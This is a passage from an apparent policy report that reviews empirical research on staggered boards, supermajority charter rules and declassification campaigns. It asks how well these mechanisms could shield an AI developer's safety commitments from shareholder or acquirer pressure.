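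That estimate is less certain than their findings about who kept control. In the statistical model that adjusts for other differences, the estimated effect is minus 8 percentage points with a standard error of 10, so the data are consistent with no loss. Bebchuk and colleagues attribute part of this uncertainty to the wide variation in returns over such a long period. They also used raw returns, without subtracting the overall movement of the stock market, but did not expect the adjustment to change their overall conclusions.

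### Why later studies found smaller effects

*Board classification and managerial entrenchment* (Bates, Becher and Lemmon, 2008) followed a panel of companies from 1990 to 2002 and reached a milder conclusion. Once a bidder had targeted them, companies with staggered boards were as likely as others to be acquired. Their shareholders earned equivalent returns from the bid and received a larger share of the total gains. Staggered boards did make a bid less likely, but an earlier version of the paper (2007) describes the effect of this on company value as "quite small".

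The studies disagree partly because they chose different cases. Bebchuk and colleagues started with hostile bids, which directors by definition resisted. Bates and colleagues started with companies and looked at their takeover activity, which usually includes deals that directors welcome. A staggered board does not obstruct a sale that the board supports, so including these deals makes the average effect look smaller. Bates and colleagues also compared all staggered boards, effective or not, with boards elected all at once. In the sample of 92 hostile bids, about one staggered board in five was ineffective.

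Bids that nobody made are harder to account for. Buyers who bid despite a staggered board are probably more determined or richer than average, so comparing their success rates with those of other bidders would understate how strong the defence is. Bebchuk and colleagues make this point about their own sample, but add that practitioners at the time seemed to underestimate staggered boards, in which case few buyers would have been deterred.

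Companies with staggered boards may also have been harder to buy for some other reason, such as managers determined to stay independent. Bebchuk and colleagues answer that 76 per cent of the staggered boards in a larger sample dated from before 1990, and that after 1990 shareholders of established companies rarely agreed to new ones. A company's protection in 1998 therefore depended mostly on decisions made a decade or more earlier. This is a reasonable answer, though a management culture can last that long.

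*Do Classified Boards Deter Takeovers?* (John, Kadyrzhanova and Lee, 2023) offers an explanation that would reconcile the two sets of results. A staggered board discourages buyers, but it also shelters poorer management, which attracts them. In a long-run average, the two effects may nearly cancel out.

John and colleagues studied listed American companies from 1990 to 2016, comparing ordinary years with merger waves, when a shock such as deregulation makes many companies in one industry worth buying at once. A buyer then has plenty of targets and can pass over those that are expensive to fight. In ordinary years, 6.8 per cent of companies without a staggered board received a bid, compared with 6.1 per cent of those with one. During merger waves the figures were 11.6 and 5.8 per cent. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that a staggered board lowered the chance of a bid in a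 wave year by 5.4 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance across the whole sample was 6.6 per cent. Averaged over all years, the effect was only 0.4 points, close to the 0.6 points that Bates and colleagues had found.

Many older studies of takeover defences found almost nothing because they compared companies that had poison pills with companies that did not. A board without a pill can adopt one within days of a bid, so both groups had the same defence available. The companies differed in how long their directors could stay in office to maintain it. John and colleagues tested the combination of pills and staggered boards using states that passed laws confirming that pills were valid. Afterwards, companies with staggered boards in those states received fewer bids, mainly during merger waves, while other companies saw no change. None of the other takeover defences they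 examined, including supermajority rules, reduced bids during merger waves.

The evidence is therefore consistent with the defence mattering little when directors are willing to sell and a great deal when they refuse. It is less certain how well it would deter a buyer of a leading AI developer. According to John and colleagues, buyers avoid a protected company because they can easily find an unprotected one in the same industry. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a buyer determined to own one of those companies would have fewer alternatives and more reason to wait.

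### Charter amendments that failed with overwhelming support

Takeover records show how staggered boards work against outsiders, while votes on charter amendments show what happens when directors want to remove a protective rule but need a supermajority to do it.

In May 2016 a charter amendment proposed by the directors of Phillips 66, an American oil refiner, failed even though more than 98 per cent of the votes cast were in favour. Hirst (2016), in *Frozen Charters*, attributes the failure to a rule requiring the support of 80 per cent of the outstanding shares, and to a change that the New York Stock Exchange had made four years earlier.

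Most investors hold shares through brokers, and many never tell the broker how to vote. New York Stock Exchange rules determine when brokers may vote those shares themselves. Until 2012, brokers could do so on many governance changes that management supported. On 25 January that year, NYSE Regulation's *Application of Rule 452 to Certain Types of Corporate Governance Proxy Proposals* (2012) ended this practice for proposals to end a staggered board, remove supermajority requirements or let shareholders call special meetings, among others. The exchange cited a recent trend in Congress and public policy against letting brokers vote without instructions. Congress had already barred them from doing so on executive pay, for example.

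In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange stopped brokers from voting on many governance proposals when the shares' owners had given no instructions. This made little difference in most votes, where a missing share counts for neither side, but on a charter amendment a missing share has the same effect as a vote against. These uninstructed shares average about 10 per cent of the total in Hirst's sample. At Phillips 66 they came to 16 per cent, leaving at most 84 per cent to vote. With 98 per cent support, the amendment needed votes from nearly 82 per cent of all shares to reach its 80 per cent threshold. It would fail if the owners of another 2 or 3 per cent did nothing.

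Hirst counted 63 charter amendments that failed in the three years after the change even though at least 90 per cent of the votes cast were in favour. He estimated that 54 of them would have passed under the old practice, assuming everyone else voted as they did. Since few companies propose an amendment in any given year, he also used companies' voting requirements and the turnout in their director elections to estimate how many would fail if they tried. He concluded that the change had left 13 to 15 per cent of American public companies unable to amend some part of their charters. He calls such charters frozen.

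The exchange was reasonably concerned that broker votes could pass a proposal most real owners opposed, since brokers have no financial stake in the company and, before 2012, generally followed management's recommendation. Hirst looked for proposals since the change that broker votes would have passed against the owners' wishes, and found no charter amendments and only one other management proposal. He prefers a rule under which brokers would vote uninstructed shares in the same proportions as other shareholders. Hirst discloses that he had been associate director of a Harvard project whose clients had pressed for the amendments at Phillips 66 and many other companies. His vote counts do not depend on that interest, but his view that the blocked amendments would have made the companies more valuable is open to dispute.

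The exchange changed how hard it was to meet supermajority rules at hundreds of companies, without a vote by any of their shareholders. An 80 per cent rule that was demanding when a company adopted it became, in some cases, impossible to satisfy. A safety commitment protected by a high threshold in a charter might outlast the technology it was written for, even if the directors, investors and outside safety experts all agreed that it needed to change.

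### Twitter's attempts to end its staggered board

In 2021 Twitter's directors proposed replacing their staggered three-year terms with annual elections. Edgett (2021), the company's general counsel, told employees on 11 May that the proposal needed approval from 80 per cent of the outstanding shares.

By the annual meeting on 27 May, 99 per cent of the votes cast were in favour. Twitter (2021) announced that the proposal was within 6 per cent of the support it required, and it adjourned that item until 24 June to collect more votes. It acknowledged that the threshold was higher than the number of shares usually represented at its meetings. The company kept soliciting votes, and both leading proxy advisers recommended the change, so it is hard to argue that the directors' support was insincere.

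Twitter's *Form 8-K* (2021), its report on the meeting to the federal regulator, shows why the task was so difficult. Shares with 82.63 per cent of the voting power were present, apparently enough, but 64.7 million of them belonged to investors who had given their brokers no instructions, and the brokers could vote those shares only on the choice of auditor.

| Twitter's meeting of 27 May 2021 | Shares | Share of votes outstanding |
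|---|---|---|
| Present at the meeting | 660.0 million | 82.6% |
| Uninstructed shares held through brokers | 64.7 million | 8.1% |
| Able to vote on contested proposals | 595.3 million | 74.5% |
| Needed to end the staggered board | about 639 million | 80% |

Even a unanimous vote that day would have left the amendment about 44 million shares short. If brokers had still been allowed to vote uninstructed shares as management recommended, support would have reached about 82 per cent and the amendment would have passed.

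The extra four weeks did not solve the problem, and Twitter's board was still staggered when shareholders considered the question again on 25 May 2022, while Elon Musk's agreed purchase of the company was pending. Turnout was too low for the proposal to pass, although Newshub's *Twitter investors block Elon Musk ally as uncertainty looms* (2022) reported that shareholders had voted against annual elections. The proposal needed the support of 80 per cent of all shares, or about 611 million, but only 602.9 million (78.95 per cent) were present (Twitter, 2022). It would have failed even if every share at the meeting had supported it.

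The same meeting showed that directors can keep a colleague who loses a shareholder vote. Egon Durban, a director whom the investment firm Silver Lake had the right to nominate, failed to win a majority of the votes cast for his re-election. As the company's guidelines required, he had already submitted a resignation that would take effect only if the board accepted it. The board rejected it the next day, after he agreed to cut back to no more than five public company boards within a year. The board attributed the shareholder vote to proxy advisers' and investors' limits on how many boards one person should join.

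Even a lower threshold can block a change that nearly all voters support. At Tesla's annual meeting in August 2022, the directors proposed to shorten their terms from three years to two and to remove the company's supermajority requirements. Bloomberg's *Tesla Investors Fail to Back Pair of Company-Supported Proposals* (2022) reported that more than 97 per cent of those who voted approved both. The proposals failed because each needed two-thirds of all shares, and fewer than two-thirds were voted. A decade after the exchange's memo, Tesla's supermajority rule therefore stayed in place even though the board wanted to remove it.

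An AI developer whose shares are widely held by small investors could have the same difficulty even with a two-thirds rule, which looks far more flexible than an 80 per cent one. It could avoid this by setting the threshold as a proportion of votes cast. If Twitter's charter had required 80 per cent of the votes cast, the 2021 amendment would have passed easily, while a proposal that split shareholders 70 to 30 would still have failed.

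The voting record covers only amendments that directors chose to put forward, so it omits companies whose directors preferred to keep their staggered boards or supermajority rules. Min (2021), in *Shareholder Voice in Corporate Charter Amendments*, points out that directors' exclusive power to propose changes lets them withhold any that would strengthen shareholders. The boards of Phillips 66, Twitter and Tesla had all recommended the amendments that failed there.

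## Studies of share prices and firm value

Most companies with staggered boards never face a hostile bid, so studying takeover fights reveals only part of what a staggered board may do. Protection from takeover may make managers complacent or let them plan for the long term, and either effect should appear in the value of companies that aren't facing a bid. Economists have looked for such effects since the 1980s and have reported losses, gains and no effect, sometimes from largely the same data.

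### Comparing companies with one another

Most of these studies measure value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. If a company's books list assets of $10 billion and its shares and debts are together worth $15 billion, its Q is 1.5, which means investors expect the assets to earn more than they cost. A low Q may be a sign of bad management, or it may mean that the company owns mostly buildings and machinery rather than patents or a reputation, which accounts largely leave out. Researchers therefore compare companies within an industry and adjust for differences such as size, age, profitability and research spending.

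The best-known comparison of this kind is *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005), which found that among more than 1,500 listed American companies between 1995 and 2002, those with staggered boards had a lower Q. Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, put the gap at roughly 17 per cent, though they add that an exact percentage cannot be calculated because the original study did not report the typical Q in its sample. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest of the working paper (2005), the gap was several times larger than the one associated with some two dozen other provisions that favour managers.

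The gap appeared where a company's charter established the staggered board. Where only the bylaws established it, shareholders could usually repeal it, and the difference was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if directors' job security caused the loss.

A comparison between companies cannot show whether the staggered board or the low value came first, though. Cheap shares attract buyers, which gives directors a reason to seek protection from a takeover, and weak managers have the same reason. In that case the low value led to the staggered board, an example of what economists call reverse causation.

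Bebchuk and Cohen tried to rule out the possibility that low value leads companies to adopt staggered boards by looking at companies that already had them in 1990. Those boards could not have been a response to troubles in the late 1990s, yet the companies that had them were still worth less later on. They offered this only as suggestive evidence. A company that was already struggling in the 1980s might have adopted a staggered board then and gone on struggling for other reasons.

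The size of the gap is also hard to explain. Bates and colleagues, whose study of takeovers found only mild effects, estimated that companies would be worth 1.1 per cent more if staggered boards did not deter bids. Amihud and colleagues calculate that the loss Bebchuk and Cohen reported was between six and sixteen times as large. Lost bids therefore cannot explain most of the loss. The rest would have to come from worse management at companies that no one was trying to buy, or from differences between companies that Bebchuk and Cohen did not account for.

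### Two court rulings as an experiment

To separate cause from effect, researchers looked for events that changed the strength of staggered boards at many companies at once, for reasons unrelated to the companies' performance. Two rulings in the Airgas dispute did this in the autumn of 2010. The Court of Chancery upheld the January bylaw, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision about six weeks later. In between, directors on other staggered boards had reason to fear the same tactic. Companies that met late in the year, as Airgas did, were the most exposed, while a company that met every February would have gained or lost very little time.

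Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2011), in *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, used these differences to study 2,633 listed companies, 47 per cent of which had staggered boards. They treated a company as exposed to the rulings if it had a staggered board and had held its last annual meeting in June or later. For each ruling, they measured the company's share return over two trading days and subtracted the return expected from movements in the market and other common factors. They combined the results for the two rulings, reversing the sign of the second because that ruling restored the protection the first had weakened.

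Exposed companies outperformed the rest by 0.48 per cent when staggered boards became weaker, or a little under $10 million for a company worth $2 billion. The difference rose to 0.83 per cent among exposed companies that were more plausible takeover targets, for example because they were small and performing badly. In separate analyses of the rulings, this group gained about 0.87 per cent after the Chancery decision and lost 0.80 per cent after the reversal.

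To check whether chance could have produced the result, they repeated the calculation for every pair of two-day periods in the first half of 2010, when no such ruling occurred. Fewer than one pair in 200 gave a difference as large as 0.83 per cent. The effect was also larger among companies with later annual meetings. It was 0.35 per cent for all companies that met in February or later, and about 0.85 per cent for those that met in October or later. A general fall in the popularity of companies with staggered boards would not explain that pattern.

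These figures probably understate what investors thought a staggered board cost them. Traders had partly anticipated both rulings, and the January bylaw would have shortened directors' terms without ending the staggering. But a two-day price change reflects traders' expectations, which may be wrong about the long-term effects. Traders may also have been responding only to a better chance of selling their shares at a premium in a takeover. That would be a gain for shareholders, but it would not show that protected companies were badly run.

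Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, returned to the rulings with a different statistical method and again concluded that investors saw staggered boards as lowering value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov then reworked the estimates and, according to a summary by Amihud and colleagues, the effect was no longer significant after adjustments to the data and the procedure. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that their results held up in a wide range of tests designed to address these objections. Individual shares often move by more than half a per cent in a day for no obvious reason, so it isn't surprising that the finding depends on which companies are included and how their returns are adjusted.

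Evidence from another event points the opposite way. In 2009 Senator Charles Schumer introduced a bill that would have eliminated staggered boards. David Larcker, Gaizka Ormazabal and Daniel Taylor found that companies with staggered boards lost value when such legislation was proposed. Because the bill also contained other reforms, its effect on share prices is harder to interpret than that of the Airgas rulings, which concerned a single question.

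### Following the same companies over time

Researchers can also deal with reverse causation by comparing each company with its own past. An example with four imaginary companies shows how this can change the answer.

| Company | Board | Q in 2000 | Q in 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Elected annually throughout | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| B | Elected annually throughout | 1.8 | 1.9 | +0.1 |
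| C | Staggered from 2002 | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| D | Staggered from 2002 | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

In 2000, before C and D staggered their boards, their average Q was 0.8 below that of A and B. By 2005 the gap had narrowed to 0.6, with averages of 1.4 and 2.0. A researcher who looks only at 2005 may conclude that staggering lowers Q by 0.6. Comparing the changes over time suggests instead that staggering raised Q by 0.2, because Q rose by 0.3 at C and D and by 0.1 at A and B.

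Economists make the second comparison with firm fixed effects, which give each company its own baseline in the statistical model. This removes all differences between companies that stay the same over the years, including unmeasured ones. The estimated effect of staggering then comes only from companies that start or stop staggering their boards. The other companies show what would have happened without a change, such as the rise of 0.1 at A and B.

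Fixed effects do not remove differences that appear at the same time as the change. Suppose C and D had both hired better chief executives in 2002, and these hires alone had raised Q by 0.2. The model's estimate of the staggered board's effect would include that increase. Directors may adopt staggered terms because they expect a recovery and do not want a buyer to get the company cheaply before it happens.

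Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe applied this method to a much longer period than earlier researchers had. The final version of their study, published in 2017, covers 1978 to 2015. Many American companies adopted staggered terms before 1990, and many abandoned them after about 2003. Few did either in the years between, which Bebchuk and Cohen studied, so data from those years provide almost no evidence of how adopting or abandoning staggered terms affects a company.

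Cremers, Litov and Sepe also found a lower Q at companies with staggered boards when they compared different companies. The relationship reversed when they followed the same companies over time. In a draft that covers the years to 2011, *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2014), they estimate that Q rose by 3.7 per cent after a company adopted a staggered board and fell by the same proportion after it gave one up. A related test put the total change over four years at 7.4 per cent. They also found that a low Q made adoption more likely, which supports the reverse-causation explanation for the older results, but did not predict which companies would abandon staggered boards.

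The three researchers checked several rival explanations. The gain was not explained by investors expecting a takeover or by companies relaxing other protections for managers at the same time. Boards with staggered terms were also no less likely to dismiss a poorly performing chief executive. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, a later CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the published study, Cremers and Sepe report similar results after pairing each company that changed its board with a similar one that did not.

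Their preferred explanation is that a staggered board lets shareholders commit to judging directors over a longer period. The gain was larger at companies that spent heavily on research or depended on close relations with customers or partners. But they found no sign that it was larger where short-term investors held more of the shares, so this gives little support to the claim that staggering works by shielding directors from impatient markets.

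One result in the 2014 draft by Cremers, Litov and Sepe fits their explanation badly. They found the same gain whether the charter or only the bylaws established the staggered board, and whether the company adopted it before or after 1985, when the Delaware Supreme Court approved the poison pill and so made staggered boards much more powerful. They take this as evidence that entrenchment, the protection of managers from removal, does not drive the results. But a bylaw that shareholders can repeal at any time is also a poor commitment device. If strong and weak staggered boards bring the same gain, the cause may be something else that happens around the time of adoption, such as a recovery from a bad period.

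### The case for an average near zero

Amihud and colleagues argue that both sides have mistaken other differences between companies for the effect of staggering. They repeated both kinds of comparison with data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. They measured value by the logarithm of Q, so their estimates are approximate percentage differences in Q.

| Comparison by Amihud and colleagues | Effect of a staggered board on Q | Statistically significant? |
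|---|---|---|
| Between companies, with Bebchuk and Cohen's adjustments | −2.3% | Yes |
| Between companies, adjusting for ten more characteristics | −1.5% | No |
| Between companies, also adjusting for other defences | 0.0% | No |
| Same companies over time, 1991–2013 | +3.1% | Yes |
| Same companies over time, 1991–2002 | −2.1% | No |
| Same companies over time, 2003–2013 | +1.9% | No |

The extra characteristics matter because they affect both a company's value and its choice of board. For example, companies with plenty of cash and other liquid assets tend to have a higher Q and are less likely to have a staggered board. If a researcher leaves liquid assets out, staggered boards look harmful only because companies without them hold more cash. Sales growth, profit margins and S&P 500 membership work the same way. In general, companies that were doing well were less likely to have staggered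 boards.

Even with the original adjustments, the estimated loss was 2.3 per cent, far below the 17 per cent that Amihud and colleagues attribute to the earlier study. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the years and the precise measure of value differ. With the ten extra characteristics, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 3.5 per cent to a gain of about half a per cent. The results are therefore consistent with a small loss but not a large one.

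The other defences in the third row of the table are poison pills, generous severance payments for executives after a takeover, limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws, and supermajority rules for mergers and for charter amendments. Each additional provision was associated with a Q 2 to 3 per cent lower. Amihud and colleagues doubt that the provisions lowered Q, since most of them do little to stop a takeover, and suggest that badly run companies tend to adopt more of them. The researchers counted the five provisions together, so they did not estimate the effect of supermajority rules separately.

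The comparison over time assumes that each company's baseline stays constant for more than twenty years, which they question. When they split the period in half and let each company have a different baseline in each part, the gain disappeared. The estimate was negative in the first half and positive in the second.

They also tried to isolate the part of a company's choice of board that had nothing to do with its value. Davidoff Solomon explains in *Do Staggered Boards Affect Firm Value?* that they used facts that help predict whether a company has a staggered board, such as incorporation in Massachusetts or California, and tested only whether the predicted part was related to value. Again they found no significant effect. The method depends on the predictors having no other link with value, which is easier to believe of a company's state of incorporation than of its past share performance,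 which they also used as a predictor.

Their conclusion is about the average effect, so a staggered board might still help some companies and harm others. They recommend against any rule that treats all companies alike.

### The dispute over statistical power

Cremers, Sepe and Masconale (2019), in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, agreed that the older comparisons between companies were misleading but rejected the finding of no effect over time. Their main objection was to splitting the data into two periods. Almost no company adopted or dropped a staggered board between 1991 and 2002, so the first period could not reveal an effect of any size. In the second, a company that changed in 2004 had only one earlier year as a baseline, and changes at the boundary between the periods dropped out. The database that Amihud and colleagues used also lacked entries for some years, so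 it recorded some changes a year late.

Cremers, Sepe and Masconale found smaller gains from staggered boards when they started their sample later. From 1996 to 2015, a staggered board raised Q by 0.098 points, or about 4.5 per cent on the logarithmic measure. With a 2000 start, the gain was 0.067 points and still significant. With a 2003 start, it was 0.024 points and no longer significant. They attribute the decline to the loss of data, although a real weakening of the effect would produce the same pattern.

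To test this explanation, they measured the method's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. They built 10,000 artificial data sets that resembled the real one, assigned staggered boards to companies at random, and then raised Q by 0.098 after every adoption and lowered it by the same amount after every removal. The fixed-effects method detected this effect in only 11 per cent of the data sets. Because the method usually misses an effect of this size, its failure to find one does not show that there is none.

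The same calculation creates a problem for their own findings, because the gain of 0.098 points came from the fixed-effects method. If the method detects a true effect only 11 per cent of the time, they were lucky to find it. Alternatively, the artificial data may have been noisier than the real data. The reported margins of error support this second explanation, since estimates in the artificial sets varied more than twice as widely as the real estimate appears to. In that case the 11 per cent figure is too low, and their calculation is weaker evidence against Amihud and colleagues than they claim.

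Cremers, Sepe and Masconale rely more on comparing Q just before a company adopts or removes a staggered board with Q shortly afterwards. In the artificial data, this method detected an immediate effect 77 per cent of the time after one year. Applied to real companies from 2003 to 2015, it showed no effect after one year and a change of about 0.11 points after three. Most of the changes in those years were removals, so the finding is mainly that companies lost value after abandoning their staggered boards. A short comparison needs less data, but it can't show whether the loss lasted, and a company may change in many other ways in three years.

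The effect of staggered boards on firm value remains unsettled. Amihud and colleagues' estimate for 2003 to 2013 has a margin of error running from a loss of more than 1 per cent to a gain of about 5 per cent. That range is compatible with no effect or with the gain their opponents report, but it makes a loss of 17 per cent much harder to defend.

### Massachusetts in 1990

Companies usually choose whether to stagger their boards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect on firm value. A law that forces them to do so removes most of this problem. In 1990 the British company BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer. The state legislature responded by requiring every public company incorporated in Massachusetts to have a staggered board. Companies could opt out, but their directors could opt back in at any time, so even those that opted out could still use the defence.

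L. Mick Swartz examined share prices on the days when legislators introduced and passed the law. According to Amihud and colleagues, he found no significant reaction among companies that had not previously had staggered boards, except that those with no other takeover defences in their charters lost 16 per cent.

Daines, Li and Wang (2017), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, looked instead at Q over the following years. They found that Q rose at innovating companies, particularly those under closer scrutiny from Wall Street. The gain seemed to come at least partly from higher spending on research and equipment and from valuable patents. They concluded that staggered boards can help young companies that depend on research investors find hard to assess. Cremers, Litov and Sepe reached a similar result by comparing Massachusetts companies with similar-sized companies in the same industries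 elsewhere.

The law did not depend on any one company's prospects, apart perhaps from Norton's, which makes reverse causation unlikely. But it applied to one state at one time. If something else helped or hurt Massachusetts companies in the early 1990s, matching them with companies in other states would not remove its effect.

Charles Wang co-wrote both the Airgas studies, which found that investors welcomed weaker staggered boards, and the Massachusetts study. Both findings can be right. The Airgas effect was strongest at companies that were small, underperforming or likely to attract a bid, where a change of control might do the most good. The Massachusetts gain was concentrated at companies whose research takes years to pay off. Amihud and colleagues expect this kind of variation to lie behind an average effect near zero.

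### What shareholder value leaves out

AI developers only partly resemble the companies in these studies. They spend heavily on research that outsiders struggle to judge, which may make the Massachusetts results seem the most relevant to them. But Amihud and colleagues, Bebchuk and Cohen, and the 2011 study of the Airgas rulings all left out companies with more than one class of voting shares. That would have excluded Anthropic, whose co-founders hold special voting shares, though the company would come closer to qualifying once most of those shares had gone. Amihud and colleagues also dropped the largest 1 per cent of companies each year because buyers rarely pursue them.

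The studies are most useful to an AI developer considering a staggered board as a way to estimate what it might cost investors. The more recent estimates mostly range from a loss of about 2 per cent to a gain of about 5 per cent. Founders who wanted a staggered board to protect a safety commitment would have some basis for telling investors that it need not be expensive, although an average is a weak guide to the effect on one unusual company.

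Share prices and Q cannot show whether a safety commitment would survive. Two developers might both have effective staggered boards. At one, the directors use their security to keep a testing rule that delays every new model and lowers the company's market value by 3 per cent. At the other, the directors abandon the same rule over a large shareholder's objections, and the company's value rises by 3 per cent. A study of firm value would count the first company as evidence against staggered boards and the second as evidence for them, even though only the first kept its commitment.

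Share prices and firm value reflect harm to people outside the company only if investors expect it to cost the company money. An accident would lower the share price if it led to lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation, but it might not if the victims could not trace the cause or could not sue.

To find out whether directors who are safe from removal keep their promises, researchers would have to record what companies promised and check again several years later. The finding by Daines and colleagues that Massachusetts companies invested more after the law comes closest in this literature, because it covers what boards did as well as what investors thought. But secure directors can defend research spending because it can eventually repay shareholders, whereas a safety commitment may never do so.

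## The campaigns to end staggered boards

From the 1990s, large investors pressed American companies to elect all their directors every year, a change known as declassification, even though economists disagreed about how staggered boards affect a company's value. No law obliged companies to agree, and where the charter set the staggered terms, only the directors could start the process, yet most large companies made the change. The number of companies with staggered boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 303 at the start of 1999 to 126 at the start of 2012 (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2013, *Towards the Declassification of S&P 500 Boards*). In July 2013, Mondaq (2013) put the share of S&P 500 companies with annual elections at 89 per cent.

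### Rising support and reluctant boards

The investors' main tool was the shareholder proposal. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a shareholder who owns a minimum amount of stock, currently between $2,000 and $25,000, place a proposal in the voting materials that the company sends to all shareholders. A proposal to end a staggered board is normally an advisory request that the directors put a charter amendment to a vote, and they may refuse even if every shareholder supports it.

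Support for proposals to end staggered boards rose from 62 per cent in 2003 to 81 per cent in 2012, according to figures from Georgeson, a firm that helps companies solicit votes, cited in *Activism and the Shift to Annual Director Elections* (Guo, Kruse and Nohel, 2014). Support also grew on a stricter measure, with one proposal in eight winning a majority of all shares outstanding in 2001 and more than half doing so by 2004.

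For years, few boards acted on these votes. Bristol-Myers, Host Marriott, Merck and Procter & Gamble each received proposals to end their staggered boards for at least 16 consecutive years, the last several of which won majorities, before agreeing in 2003 or 2004. In *Activism and the Move toward Annual Director Elections*, Nohel counts 62 companies that dropped staggered boards from 1988 to 2002, compared with 467 that did so or proposed to from 2003 to 2010. He attributes the change to the collapse of the technology bubble and the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, after which shareholders and politicians demanded more accountability from directors.

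By 2012 the outcome of a vote on ending a staggered board had become easy to predict. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two leading proxy advisers, recommended voting for annual elections. BlackRock, Vanguard, American Funds, TIAA-CREF and the California pension fund CalPERS all had written policies in favour. BlackRock gave up its own staggered board in 2012 after an agreement with an Illinois public pension investor.

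### The Harvard Shareholder Rights Project

Lucian Bebchuk, whose studies of takeovers and firm value had made the best-known case against staggered boards, directed the campaign that completed their removal at most large companies. His Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard Law School worked for seven public pension funds and a charitable foundation, which together held more than $400 billion in assets. An earlier organisation, the American Corporate Governance Institute, had used the same approach for two of these investors in 2011. *Contributing to the Declassification of 21 S&P 500 Companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports that this first year of work helped end staggered boards at 21 companies.

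The project's staff chose companies with staggered boards, drafted an advisory proposal for each, submitted it on behalf of a shareholder, and then offered to negotiate. A company that settled promised to put a binding charter amendment to a shareholder vote, with the directors' support. If a company refused, shareholders voted on the advisory proposal, and the staff took the result back to the directors.

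For the 2012 annual meetings the project's investors submitted proposals to 89 companies in the S&P 500.

| What happened in 2012 | Companies |
|---|---|
| The company agreed to propose annual elections | 48 |
| The company refused, and shareholders backed the proposal | 38 |
| The company refused, and shareholders narrowly rejected the proposal | 2 |
| The company postponed its annual meeting to 2013 | 1 |

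The 38 successful proposals won an average of 82 per cent of the votes cast. One of them was at Airgas, whose staggered board had helped it defeat a takeover bid by Air Products the year before.

Of the 48 companies that settled, 37 held their binding votes in 2012. The amendment passed at 31 of them, with an average of 99.2 per cent of the votes cast. At the other six, it won an average of 95.5 per cent of the votes cast but failed because each company required the support of 80 per cent of all outstanding shares. In total, 42 large companies ended their staggered boards that year through the work of the project and its investors, including companies that had settled in 2011 and a few that changed their bylaws.

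Over 2012 and 2013, the project's investors submitted proposals to 122 companies in the S&P 500 or the Fortune 500, according to *Toward the Declassification of S&P 500 Boards* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2013). *Toward Board Declassification in 100 S&P 500 and Fortune 500 Companies* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2014) reports that 100 companies agreed to move to annual elections and 81 had done so by the end of 2013. Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee expected fewer than 10 per cent of S&P 500 companies to have a staggered board by the end of 2014. In the 2014 round, three-quarters of the targeted companies had settled by March, according to *75% of 2014 Engagements Have Already Produced Agreements to Declassify* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2014).

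These are the project's own counts, and some of the companies would probably have changed without it. The number of staggered boards in the S&P 500 had been falling by about 14 a year before 2012, so 42 in a single year was roughly three times the earlier pace. The campaign's opponents do not dispute its effectiveness. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2018) thought support from ISS and Glass Lewis had "very likely" produced many further declassifications, and complained that the professors had acted on a "naked correlation" between staggered boards and low value. In *Did Harvard Violate Federal Securities Law?*, Gallagher and Grundfest (2014) went further and questioned whether the proposals were lawful. Daniel Gallagher was an SEC commissioner at the time, and Joseph Grundfest had been one in the 1980s.

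### Why directors gave up their own protection

These votes were advisory, so the directors of a Delaware company with staggered terms in its charter could have ignored every one of them. Nobody could have sued them merely for disagreeing.

Directors gave way partly to protect their own re-election. On a staggered board of nine, the three directors who stand each year take the blame for what all nine decided. Nohel points out that boards that ignored a majority vote risked a campaign to withhold votes from their members, or an attempt to unseat them. *Undoing the Powerful Anti-Takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Guo, Kruse and Nohel, 2006) quotes ISS's observation after the 2004 season that companies that had refused to act on majority votes "did so at their peril". A director who loses a re-election vote may keep the seat, as Egon Durban did when Twitter's board retained him in 2022, but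 few directors of large companies want shareholders to reject them publicly.

Directors also gave up little by agreeing, because they could usually finish their existing terms. Suppose a company with nine directors in three equal classes wins approval for annual elections in May 2010, at a meeting that also elects one class to a last three-year term. The second class stands for a one-year term in May 2011. The second and third classes both stand in May 2012, and all nine directors stand in May 2013. A challenger who appeared just after the 2010 vote could win six seats, a majority, in May 2012. Under the old terms, it could have won a majority by the same date, but it would have needed to win two elections instead of one.

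In 2009 and 2010, more than 60 per cent of the companies that gave up staggered terms chose the slowest schedule. Nohel reads this as stalling, since no law prevents all the directors from standing for election at once. That is probably right for many companies, but some shareholders had asked for the slow schedule. For example, the investor Gerald Armstrong's proposal at OGE Energy specified that directors should serve out their terms.

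The largest companies had less to lose by giving up their staggered boards to please investors, because they had less reason to expect a hostile bid. Mondaq (2014) notes that S&P 100 companies are hard to take over because of their size, and that the proportion of them with staggered boards fell from about 47 per cent in the early 2000s to 10 per cent in 2014.

Chesapeake Energy, an Oklahoma gas producer, held out longer than most. Armstrong's proposals won majorities there in 2008 and 2009, the second with 86.2 per cent of the votes cast. The company kept its staggered board and, according to Guo and colleagues, persuaded the Oklahoma legislature to require one at every listed company incorporated in the state. In 2012 the investor Carl Icahn and the fund manager Southeastern Asset Management, which together held about 21 per cent of the shares, began a campaign that ended with five new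 independent directors and a new chairman. The new board announced in January 2013 that Chesapeake would move to Delaware unless Oklahoma dropped the requirement. The governor signed the repeal in March, and the company said that all its directors would stand for election at the next meeting.

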